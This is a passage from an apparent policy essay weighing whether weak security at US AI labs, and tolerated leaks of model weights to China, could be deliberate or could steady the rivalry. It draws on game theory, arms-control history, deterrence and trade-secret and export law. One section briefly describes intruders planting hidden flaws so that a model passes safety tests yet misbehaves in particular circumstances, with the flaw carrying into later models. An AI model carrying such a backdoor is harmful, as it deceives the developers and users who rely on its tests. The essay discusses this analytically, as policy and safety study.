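The US government has also prosecuted a thief when it could reach him. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer in California, began copying the company's files on AI chips and data centres in 2022. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 and won a conviction in January 2026. The case shows that the government will go to trial over AI secrets even when the beneficiaries are in China, but not how many similar thefts investigators missed or chose not to pursue.

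Prosecuting the distillers would be much harder, because most of them are in China. The law is also less clear. Just Security notes that nobody has settled whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. Charges over the fraudulent accounts might fit better, but the US still could not arrest suspects in China.

The government has been more cautious about rules that might slow its own labs. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to submit frontier models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had set the limit at 90 days. According to The Next Web, the White House withdrew that draft in May because of worries that it would make the US less competitive with China. Compliance with the final order is voluntary, and officials cannot use it to block a release. Testing a model before release also does not by itself prevent its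 theft.

U.S. officials reason much like the labs in the game. They avoid measures that would slow American companies because they fear that China will catch up, even though weak security could also help it do so.

*China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using the company's Mythos models after its chief executive called them dangerous. The government later lifted the ban. Anthropic has also reportedly placed about six engineers inside the NSA to adapt Mythos for the agency's operations, which could include hacking Chinese networks. If the US government uses Mythos against China, it has a strong reason to keep China from getting it.

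On 30 November 2026, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) was still urging Washington to treat the labs' security as the government's responsibility and not as "a private business decision". A week later, the NSA said that it was working with the labs to defend against foreign intelligence services, which were "actively targeting their models, research, and people", and denied that it was slowing down the technology (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The statement gives no details of the help, so it is too early to say how much difference the help will make.

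### Whether Washington held back for trade or diplomacy

The US government can go beyond warnings by adding foreign organisations to its Entity List, which means they need a licence to receive American technology. To add a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe" that it threatens US security or foreign policy. They added Zhipu, now called Z.AI, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. In 2026, Just Security wrote that companies that had copied American models faced "no meaningful legal or commercial consequences". It argued that officials should add DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax to the list for distillation, and impose financial sanctions if that failed.

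There is no publicly documented case of Washington holding back a response to AI theft for the sake of trade or diplomacy. The closest case is its suspension of the Affiliates Rule until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. The rule automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any firm that listed companies own at least half of. Without it, listed Chinese companies have sometimes set up new subsidiaries within weeks to carry on as before.

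This shows that the US will relax a technology control to get something else it wants from China. But the rule covers exports in general and was not a punishment for theft. Washington also suspended it openly, as part of a negotiated deal, which is almost the opposite of a deniable leak. In January 2026 the government also publicly eased its policy on selling certain advanced chips to Chinese buyers. A president who wants to help China's AI companies a little can do so legally, without relying on weak security at AI labs.

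Fear of retaliation may also have held officials back. Just Security warned that China could restrict exports of critical minerals, some of which the US has little capacity to process. According to Martindale, China threatened "countermeasures" in September 2026 if the US tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

A government that holds back out of fear would still be glad if the copying stopped by itself, as would the lax labs. Tolerating the leak for its benefits would mean believing that the copying itself is useful, for example because it keeps China content with its position in AI. Nobody has produced evidence that American officials believe this.

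### China guards its own models

China seems to be getting stricter about losing its AI technology, which one would not expect if the two countries had an understanding that each would let the other take its technology. In July 2026 Chinese officials were discussing whether to charge people who steal or leak the country's AI technology under its national security law, according to Reuters' sources, whom Zafar cites. They had also met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss restricting access to the best Chinese models. In April, regulators stopped Meta from buying Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up, for $2 billion.

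The discussions about theft are evidence against the idea that China is reciprocating America's lax security with lax security of its own. But they may have led to no action, and a country can guard its own secrets while tacitly accepting that its rival will steal some.

### Which explanation fits best

The labs' conduct best fits the game, combined with some ordinary negligence. They adopt cheap security measures, put off expensive ones, and ask the government to require them of every lab. Their failures also seem fairly general, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to keep out other strong states while letting China in.

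Washington was slow to respond to distillation, and its main responses so far have been warnings and advice. This looks like early negligence followed by a real effort, limited by fears of slowing American companies and provoking China. The lack of sanctions is the strongest evidence of toleration, because officials knew about the copying and had the power to impose them. But fear of retaliation explains the lack of sanctions at least as well, and Washington probably would not have issued its public advisory if it had wanted the copying to continue.

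This evidence comes largely from what the labs and the government chose to publish. They have good reason to publicise their security efforts but not a decision to tolerate leaks to China, so the public record would look somewhat like this even if a few officials had quietly made such a decision. A memo in which an official argued against closing a leak because China's progress was useful would be much stronger evidence of toleration than anything now public. So would a sanctions case that officials had finished preparing and then dropped just before a summit.

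The NSA's work with the labs may also make the labs' motives clearer. If the government paid for protection and required it of every lab, a lab that still guarded its weights poorly could no longer blame competitive pressure.

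## Whether leakage would keep AI powers in balance

Even unintended leaks could make the rivalry between the United States and China safer. If neither country can keep a lead, neither gains much by rushing for one, and neither has to fear that the other will dominate it. Some people who worry about an AI race have therefore asked whether better lab security would make the race worse.

### Does theft make racing less worthwhile?

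Peter Jordan made this case in *Hot Take*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, by comparing two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so only philanthropists would fund AGI. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race would be huge. The real world is between the two, and Jordan suggested that each improvement in security moves it closer to the second.

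*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related argument about states. People who favour racing hope for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist. That may require being many steps ahead instead of one, and a competent rival that can steal each new model will never be many steps behind. The paper gives these payoffs for racing and holding back, with A's first:

| | B holds back | B races |
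|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one that keeps two competing labs lax, so both race and get 1. But suppose a side that holds back can steal what the other builds. The lone racer's payoff might fall from 4 to 2.5, and the thief's might rise from 0 to 1.5. Each side would then do better by holding back, whether its rival held back (3 instead of 2.5) or raced (1.5 instead of 1), so the possibility of theft would end the race.

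The obvious objection is that the race is going on anyway. Jordan conceded that by his reasoning nobody should be investing heavily in AGI while security is so weak, yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion in its latest funding round. He said this confused him and asked readers to explain it.

Part of the answer may be that investors don't think theft is certain. Suppose a model costs 10 to train and is worth 30 if nobody steals it and 8 if somebody does. Training it is worthwhile unless the chance of theft is above 91%. Investors may think the chance is much lower, since according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no known publicly confirmed thefts of weights as of December 2025.

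A lab bears little of the harm when a foreign state steals from it. If a Chinese spy agency stole Claude, American banks would not buy the copy, so Anthropic would keep their business, but the US government's strategic lead would shrink. Jordan's argument therefore applies better to governments that pay for AI to get ahead of a rival than to the companies that now do most of the spending.

Even for governments, the argument holds only if the thief gains a lot from the stolen model. If the thief has few chips, the lone racer might still get 3.5 in the table, and racing against a restrained rival would again be the better choice.

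Jordan also left misuse out of his argument. He wrote that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse.

### Can leaks show each side what the other is doing?

*Contain and verify*, a LessWrong post by someone who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, argues that the US would still face a complicated situation if it built AGI first and did so safely. One reader replied that poor security might help, because if the US and its rival leaked or spied enough, each would know roughly what the other had and neither could gain a decisive lead. The reader did not expect this balance to be very stable, but thought it might make formal inspections easier to accept, since both sides would already have lost many of their secrets.

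Game theory offers some support for the idea that rivals who can observe each other are more likely to show restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms developing a dangerous technology, each of which can stop for good at any time. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would like to stop if the other does too. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out only after a long delay, a firm that stops may fall too far behind before its rival follows, so both may continue until disaster occurs.

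In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the same two economists model firms that can slow down and speed up again. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models until release, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A spy who reports on unreleased models would let the rival respond sooner. Both papers are about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the US and China.

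But better information doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm is also unsure whether its rival is the kind that will never stop. When trust is moderate, faster news can at first discourage firms from stopping early, because a firm loses less by waiting to see whether the other stops. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster. Leaks may give two countries more information about each other, but a country that keeps finding foreign spies in its labs is unlikely to become more trusting.

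Leaks may also run mostly one way. The leading US labs cannot reliably keep out a strong state, while China seems to be getting stricter about its own AI secrets. If China can see into US labs but the US can't see into Chinese ones, the US will not know whether China has slowed down, so it will be reluctant to slow down itself. Chinese companies publish many of their models, but a published model reveals little about what a company is training now.

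Even if leaks ran equally in both directions, China would get better technology from them, while the US would mostly get reassurance.

Spies can also be wrong. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that the mere belief that an adversary is months from AGI could be destabilising, because its rivals will act on rumours. A stolen memo in which a lab's managers exaggerate their next model's abilities to investors might be worse than no information.

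### Why a state may refuse to be watched

In 2016 the world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states do not save most of this money by agreeing to arm less. They argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating but not so much that it could help the other side win a war, and that often no level of monitoring does both.

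Their model shows how much monitoring a deal needs. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 1 and has a 10% chance of succeeding this year, and success is worth 100. Cheating brings an average gain of 9. Suppose also that keeping the deal is worth 20, which a cheater loses if caught. To deter cheating, the chance of being caught must be at least 45%. Success always exposes the cheater, which accounts for 10 percentage points, so monitors have to catch about 39% of the programmes that have not yet succeeded. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, they have to catch about 94%.

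A limit on AI would probably need monitoring near the high end, because progress is fast and a dangerous training run can look much like a commercial one.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without any inspections. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies could count them. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain resisted partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were.

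Iraq was a more extreme case. To prove that it had given up weapons of mass destruction, Saddam Hussein's government would have had to let inspectors into his palaces and the office that handled his personal security while the US was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at these places. Many American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the US invaded in 2003.

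Spying on an AI lab resembles weapons inspections in Saddam Hussein's palaces, in that the access needed to check on a rival can also be used against it. An intruder who reads a lab's code to find out what it is training can also copy the code, whereas a spy who counts battleships from outside a shipyard cannot take one.

Coe and Vaynman's theory somewhat supports the idea that leaks would make inspections easier to accept. They argue that inspections are least risky where there are few other secrets nearby, and a thoroughly penetrated lab has few secrets left. But a lab rarely knows how much it has lost, so it would probably still want to protect anything that might still be secret.

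Deliberate monitoring can also reveal much less than a leak, because the parties can limit what inspectors see but cannot restrict a thief in the same way. When the US and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the Americans first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, but later realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The treaty instead relied on narrower inspections, and the Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

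### Would a rival that can steal be less likely to attack?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a superpower will sabotage any rival AI project that might escape human control or give the rival dominance. The superpower could start by hacking the project and, in an extreme case, fire missiles at its data centres. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it could deter states from racing to superintelligence.

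A state that expects to copy its rival's best model has less reason to attack that rival's AI project. Delaney lists this in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* as one reason China might not carry out such attacks. If China can still steal weights late in the race, the US may never get a large lead.

Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks it is 60% likely to delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or other attacks, and the US is then 60% likely to back down. These estimates imply a 42% chance of serious attacks and about a 25% chance that the attacks, or the threat of them, hold the US back.

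If the ability to steal models halved China's willingness to attack, the chance of serious attacks would fall to 21%, but the chance that MAIM slows the race would also fall, to about 13%. That would be good for someone who wants to avoid a war but bad for anyone counting on MAIM to slow AI down.

Hendrycks and colleagues favour more openness between the powers. They suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a project follows the rules, so that states don't have to guess when deciding whether to sabotage it. They also think it implausible to secure the labs against a superpower. Doing so could take years of extreme effort and would drive away foreign researchers. Chinese nationals alone make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues say tighter security would also make escalation more likely.

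Delaney reasons that a rival has less need to escalate to missiles if it can monitor a project and disable it by hacking. He therefore includes "Don't pursue cybersecurity level 5" among the policies that might suit people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence.

Neither work recommends leaving weights unguarded. Hendrycks and colleagues want labs to be able to keep out well-resourced terrorists and employees who might release the weights for ideological reasons. They fear that terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use a stolen model to make biological weapons. Keeping out these groups requires roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, so a lab could in principle do it while remaining vulnerable to the strongest states. The lab would still depend on any state that stole the weights to guard its copy well.

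Theft could also make an attack more likely. When Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of how a conflict might escalate, they group the theft of weights with covert attacks that damage training runs. An American president who discovered such a theft might treat it as the first move of an attack.

Weak security also gives a rival more means to attack, even if it has less motive. A security flaw that lets China copy a model may also let it corrupt the next one. And if China lacks the chips to use its copy well, what it learns from the model may only convince it that the US is about to pull far ahead.

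The US would have a new reason to sabotage China, because China would now have a project worth sabotaging. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* discusses, a foreign power gets the weights of a model called Agent-2, which sets off a sprint to copy and scale it up. Fiction is poor evidence of what governments would do, but such a sprint is at least as plausible as both sides relaxing.

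### How a theft could make the leader rush

An example from an online discussion shows how theft could affect the leader's behaviour. Suppose a US lab has a model that can do about 90% of AI research. Using all its chips, the lab needs four months to train a much better model and another four to reach superintelligence. China has a fifth as many chips, so each step takes it 20 months. If it has stolen the first model, it needs 40 months to reach superintelligence. If it hasn't, it first needs about 18 months to build an equivalent, for a total of about 58.

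The theft seems at first to do little harm, because the US lab could spend half its chips on safety, take 16 months instead of 8, and still finish two years before China.

But nobody would know these numbers in advance. Suppose the lab thinks each of its own steps could take anywhere from 2 to 8 months at full speed. It knows much less about China's programme, so it thinks each Chinese step could take from 5 to 80. It also thinks that China would need 12 to 24 months to build its own version of the first model. If all the steps in a row of the table turn out fast together or slow together, the months to superintelligence are:

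| | Fast | Expected | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lab at full speed | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| US lab with half its chips on safety | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| China with stolen weights | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| China without them | 22 | 58 | 184 |

After a theft, the lab has to consider that China might finish in 10 months, while the lab expects to need 16 if it is careful. Without the theft, China would need 22 months even if it moved fast. The theft cuts China's expected time by 18 months, but it matters most if China moves fast, because the lab then loses the time it planned to spend on safety.

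A small chance of losing to China can be enough to make the lab rush. Suppose the lab puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% if it is careful and 10% if it rushes, and thinks losing would be 60% as bad as a catastrophe. After a theft, it puts the chance of losing at 20% if it is careful and 5% if it rushes. If a catastrophe counts as 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 2 + 0.6 × 20 = 14 from being careful and 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 13 from rushing, so the lab rushes. If there had been no theft and a careful lab had only a 1% chance of losing, the expected harm would have been 2.6 from being careful and at least 10 from rushing, so the lab would have been careful.

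China faces a similar choice, and neither side can check whether the other is spending half its chips on safety, so each may assume the other is rushing.

The table exaggerates the danger somewhat, because much of the uncertainty affects both sides. If superintelligence is easier to build than expected, the US lab will also finish sooner. On the expected figures, China would have to work 2.5 times as fast as its chips suggest to catch a careful lab after a theft. It might manage this with hidden chips, a better training method or no safety work. If China had one-eleventh of the chips instead of a fifth, it would have to work 5.5 times as fast as they suggest. But without the stolen weights, China could not catch the lab at any speed, because it would still be building its own version of the first model when the lab finished.

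The 18-month delay may be an overestimate. In April 2026 DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If China needed only six months to build an equivalent model, it could catch up with a careful lab without stealing anything by working four times as fast as expected from its chips. Preventing theft would then gain the lab less time. However, DeepSeek's estimate compares released models, and the labs' unreleased ones may be further ahead.

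### Does a close race make people more careful?

The example assumes that a leader becomes less careful as its lead shrinks. Tom and Rose make the same assumption in a LessWrong post about whether the West should merge its AGI projects. They argue that a larger lead lets the US slow down later, and that better security effectively enlarges the lead because the US no longer has to account for theft. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, also recommends extending the lead to gain time to manage the risks of automated AI research.

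An article in Lawfare reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that if the two countries were level, racing would be against both their interests, since each would risk total defeat. Even if this is good advice, governments may not take it, because each would need to believe that the other was holding back.

A little experimental evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which pairs of people played a game, choosing between safe and unsafe development each round. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and earned the player more, but increased the risk of a setback if that player won or tied.

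Players who were behind tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. After both players chose the safe option, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of making an unsafe choice next by about a quarter. This result was exploratory, and it was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The evidence that players copied each other was clearer. An unsafe choice by one player raised the other's odds of making one in the next round by about 80%.

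If governments behave like these players, a theft would make the leader less careful and the thief more careful, because it narrows the gap between them. The leader's behaviour matters more at first, since the leader is closer to building a dangerous model. After the theft, both countries have that model, and a single unsafe move by either may lead to a series of them.

### When leaks would steady the rivalry

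Leaks are most likely to stabilize the rivalry if they reveal what each side is building without providing the means to build it. A leaked report that a lab has paused a training run can encourage its rival to pause too, while leaked model weights give the rival another way to compete.

The leaks would also have to run in both directions and be accurate enough for each government to trust what it learned. Each would have to treat spying as routine, as the superpowers came to treat reconnaissance satellites, rather than as the start of an attack.

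If weights leak, the effect on the balance of power depends on how many chips the thief has. A thief with about as many chips as the leader could expect to keep up, so it would have less reason to attack, and the leader would gain less by racing. A thief with very few chips could not use the model well enough to threaten the leader. The most dangerous case is probably in between, where the thief has enough chips that the leader cannot rule out defeat but too few to feel safe.

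Both sides have years to respond to the theft of an ordinary chatbot, but if the stolen model can do most of AI research, the leader may have only months, and it would have to use time that would otherwise go to safety work.

The US and China currently meet few of the conditions under which leakage would steady their rivalry. China has far fewer chips, the US probably knows less about China's labs than China knows about American ones, and AI is already doing a large share of the leading labs' research. A leak of weights would therefore be more likely to unsettle the rivalry than to steady it, and this becomes more likely with each new model. Leaks about the labs' plans and progress might still reassure the two governments, but narrow inspections could do the same without leaving the weights exposed.

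## What tolerated leakage costs in trust and control

A US lab or the US government could decide, despite these risks, to let China copy some American AI by leaving a security gap open. No public evidence shows that anyone has done this. Even if sharing the technology were a good idea, the owner would give up a lot by doing it through a leak.

### Who gets it

A security gap that lets in China's intelligence services may also let in Russia's, or a criminal group that has bought good tools. If five other groups each had an independent 20% chance of finding the gap within a year, the chance that at least one would find it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The risk is lower if only the best intelligence services could use the gap, but the owner would have to guess how capable the other groups are.

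The first thief then decides where the copy goes next, and it might go to the military. Just Security cites research by the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, that found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. A Chinese company might also publish a model it built with leaked technology, as several do with their own models, and then anyone could have it.

The thief might also lose the stolen weights to someone else. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that security researchers found a way into DeepSeek's databases in January 2025. An American lab that let a Chinese lab copy its weights would be relying on that lab's security without having any agreement with it.

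### What the thief takes, and when

A lab that tolerates a leak may expect to lose a particular model, perhaps the version it already sells, but an intruder will look for the most useful one. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on lab security, lists several kinds of model that labs keep for their own use. Some have no safeguards, because staff need them for testing. Researchers train others to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour, or give them extra training in a subject such as biology to find out how dangerous a model could become. A thief who takes one of these models does not have to undo the safety training.

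Unreleased models are also often more capable than the ones on sale. AI Frontiers gives the example of an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition months before the company planned to release it. A rival that wants to match the leading labs instead of trailing them needs models like that.

A leak also reduces the owner's control over when others get access to a model. In April 2026, Anthropic began releasing Mythos Preview to a limited group. On the same day, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group of users reached the model through access meant for an outside contractor. Anthropic did not want that leak and shut it off quickly, but an owner that tolerated a leak would have no more control over its timing.

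The owner also cannot withdraw access to a model once a rival has stolen a copy. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The shutdown would not have stopped a stolen copy from running.

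*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the same problem with models that developers publish on purpose. Developers cannot recall these models, and users can bypass the built-in safeguards. A developer that publishes a model can at least decide beforehand whether it is safe enough.

### Intruders who change the model

AI Frontiers points out that saboteurs get into a lab the same way thieves do. An owner that leaves a gap open for copying may therefore also let people alter its models. Limits on how fast data can leave a lab make terabytes of weights harder to steal, but they don't stop an intruder from changing them.

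The lab might not notice that someone has altered its model. In 2024 researchers showed that a model can pass all its safety tests and still misbehave in particular circumstances. If the lab uses the altered model to help build the next one, the flaw could carry over to that model and to later ones.

A lab that tolerates a leak accepts doubt about whether its models have been tampered with for as long as the security gap stays open. Suppose it discovers in June that an intruder could have changed its models since January, and it has trained three new ones since then. It can check all three, along with any training data they produced, or go back to the last version it trusts and lose up to six months of work. Even if the checks find nothing, a well-hidden change may remain.

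A rival that plans to copy a lab's models has a reason not to tamper with them, but it could take a clean copy first and tamper afterwards. Anyone else who finds the same security gap may not care about the model's quality.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They promptly told the US government and discussed with it what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Nobody has reported a leak of the findings.

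The public learned enough to protect itself by moving to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses.

In July 2026, by contrast, Anthropic chose to publish two attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One was on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other was on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. A lab that controls its secrets can publish harmless findings and withhold dangerous ones, but an intruder can take both.

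Disclosure was difficult even with that control. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the problem as how to warn people without causing panic or helping adversaries. Mixed messages in the days before the statement had left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was, and the price of Bitcoin fell sharply. If somebody else had released the details first, the labs and the government would have had no say in the disclosure.

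Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. If a rival found the same weaknesses by itself at the end of 2027, those systems would already be safe. If the findings leaked to it in December 2026, it would have up to six months to attack those systems, and longer to attack organisations that move more slowly.

The two companies argue that adversaries could make similar discoveries anyway. If so, a leak would only make the danger arrive sooner, but the secrecy is meant to give everyone time to switch.

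This example also shows how little an owner knows about what it is agreeing to leak. A manager who left a gap open in January 2026 with a chatbot in mind could hardly have known that by December the lab would also have ways to attack the internet's encryption. To keep the leak harmless, someone would have to review everything behind the gap each time the lab made a discovery.

### What the rival would think

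A tolerated leak would give China technology, but it would not commit the US to sharing the next model or to refraining from using a better one against China.

Chinese officials would also have good reason to suspect a trap, since the US fed the KGB faulty designs in the 1980s. They might spend months testing the model, or use it only for unimportant work. A leak meant to reassure them would then lose much of its effect.

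An ordinary fault in a leaked model could do a lot of damage. Suppose China used the model to help run part of its power grid, and a bug caused a blackout. Chinese officials might well conclude that the Americans had planned it. Washington could not explain the bug without admitting that it knew China had the model. If the lab had shared the model openly, it could send engineers to help find the cause.

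### What allies would think

The US asks other countries to do a lot to keep its technology from China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for US companies there. The rule's official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". The department may respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on the chips those countries can buy.

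The rule also covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure of chip power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

A Malaysian official who had to investigate a few hundred rented chips could reasonably be angry to learn that Washington had let China copy a model trained on tens of thousands. Malaysia might not complain publicly, but it could assign fewer inspectors to such cases. The US would find it hard to punish another government for tolerating evasion after doing the same itself.

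### What staff, investors and the public would think

In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI, and that hospitals and water plants would be among the targets (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). If it came out that one of these labs had knowingly left a model good at hacking within a rival's reach, people would conclude either that the lab had not meant the warning, or that it had meant it and accepted the danger for everyone else.

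The lab's security staff would learn that while they were working to close security gaps, their managers had wanted one left open. Some would probably resign. Those who stayed might be slower to report the next intruder, because their managers might have allowed that intrusion too.

Investors pay for technology that competitors do not have. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing in September to sell shares to the public. They had to persuade investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. If a lab hid a leak it had allowed, shareholders who found out could sue it for misleading them.

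Tolerated leakage would also weaken outside checks. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. The auditors are meant to assess model safety, so they may never examine a security gap. If they did, a lab that tolerated it would have to deceive them or tell them it was tolerating the leak. If either became known, audits of the other five companies would be less believable.

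### Suspicion in later agreements

Once a government has been caught allowing one leak, people will doubt its innocence in later ones. The analyst in an earlier example started with a 5% chance that weak security was deliberate, and seeing weak security hardly changed her estimate. After an exposed case, she might start at 50%, and the next instance of weak security would raise her estimate to about 53%, even if it was an honest failure. American allies and members of Congress would probably reason similarly.

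Tolerating leaks would make an AI treaty harder to reach. Each side would probably have to declare which models it had and who else had copies. A government known to have hidden a transfer would have trouble getting anyone to believe its declarations, so its rival might demand much more intrusive inspections.

### Trade secrets and "reasonable measures"

US law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. In a criminal case the government must prove that the owner did so, according to *Trade Secret—Defined*, jury guidance from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Information that an employee has memorised can still be a trade secret, but the employee's general skills cannot, so the law only partly protects the know-how in engineers' heads.

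The measures do not have to be perfect. Linwei Ding's lawyers argued that Google had failed to take reasonable measures to protect its secrets. More than 160,000 people could open many of the 105 documents in the case, and some of the documents had no confidentiality notice (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*). The jury still convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). A lab is therefore unlikely to lose its trade secret rights through weak security alone.

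A lab that knew about an intruder and did nothing would be in a much worse position. If a memo about the decision came to light, anyone else who took the same material could use the memo to argue that the lab had not made a serious effort to keep the material secret. The lab might then lose trade secret protection against American competitors as well as Chinese ones.

Whether precautions count as reasonable also depends on the threat. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says that precautions against stagecoach robbery are unlikely to satisfy a court when the danger is digital piracy. The labs have said publicly that states want their models, so courts may come to expect stronger precautions from the labs than from most companies.

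If officials tolerated the leak without telling the lab, the lab's own security measures might still be reasonable. But the government would find it awkward to prosecute a thief it had decided to leave alone.

### Export rules and model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, the definition now in force, covers sending items abroad and also releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Under this definition, an engineer in San Francisco who shows controlled source code to a visiting Chinese colleague has exported it to China.

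Under a related provision, any act that causes such a release needs the same permission as an export, including a release through "access information" such as passwords. Because these rules cover what people do, a manager who gave an intruder a password to controlled technology would probably break them, but it is much less clear that a manager who ignored a warning would. The legal risk is therefore greater for someone who arranges a disguised transfer than for someone who tolerates a leak.

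In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department created an export category for certain model weights as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally removed the category on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The export rules have had no separate category for weights since then.

The government can still restrict a particular model by writing to the company that makes it, as it did with Anthropic in June. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the law probably did not support that order, because a customer who sends a question to a model never sees its weights or code. Giving someone the weights probably would count as a release, according to the article. At least one company has challenged the order in court.

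A lab might therefore need no licence at present to send weights to a foreign company, unless Commerce had restricted that model or the recipient was on a restricted list or worked for military intelligence. The law may thus let labs share with China openly rather than through a leak, but the political obstacles to doing so are much larger than the legal ones.

### If an open deal is impossible

Someone who favours a leak could concede all these drawbacks and still argue that a leak is the only way to share, because Congress would never allow an open deal. Congress probably wouldn't allow one for the weights of a frontier model at the moment.

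This is less true of other kinds of help. The US government openly eased sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to Chinese buyers in January 2026. Just Security calls for heavy restrictions on Chinese AI companies but would exempt talks about AI safety. The December statement on encryption gave Chinese and American organisations the same warning and remedy, without explaining how to carry out the attacks.

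A leak is easiest to justify if it contains only methods for keeping AI systems under control. These have no safeguards to strip out, and it might not matter much if Russia got them too. But if the owner is happy for anyone to have them, it can publish them. A leak makes sense only for methods that are safe in China's hands and dangerous in somebody else's, and it is a poor way to get methods to China while keeping them from others.

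Leaking also only postpones the political trouble. Suppose 20 people know that a leak is deliberate, and each has a 3% chance per year of telling someone who makes it public. The chance of exposure is then about 46% in the first year and 84% within three. If each person's yearly chance is instead 0.3%, the figures are about 6% and 16%. Some secrets of this kind do last, as the decades of silence about the CIA and Khan suggest. But Beijing could also reveal this one whenever it most wanted to embarrass the president.

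If the leak came out, Congress would be angry about the deception as well as the sharing. It might then forbid even the modest cooperation on safety that was possible before.

### A leak compared with an acknowledged transfer

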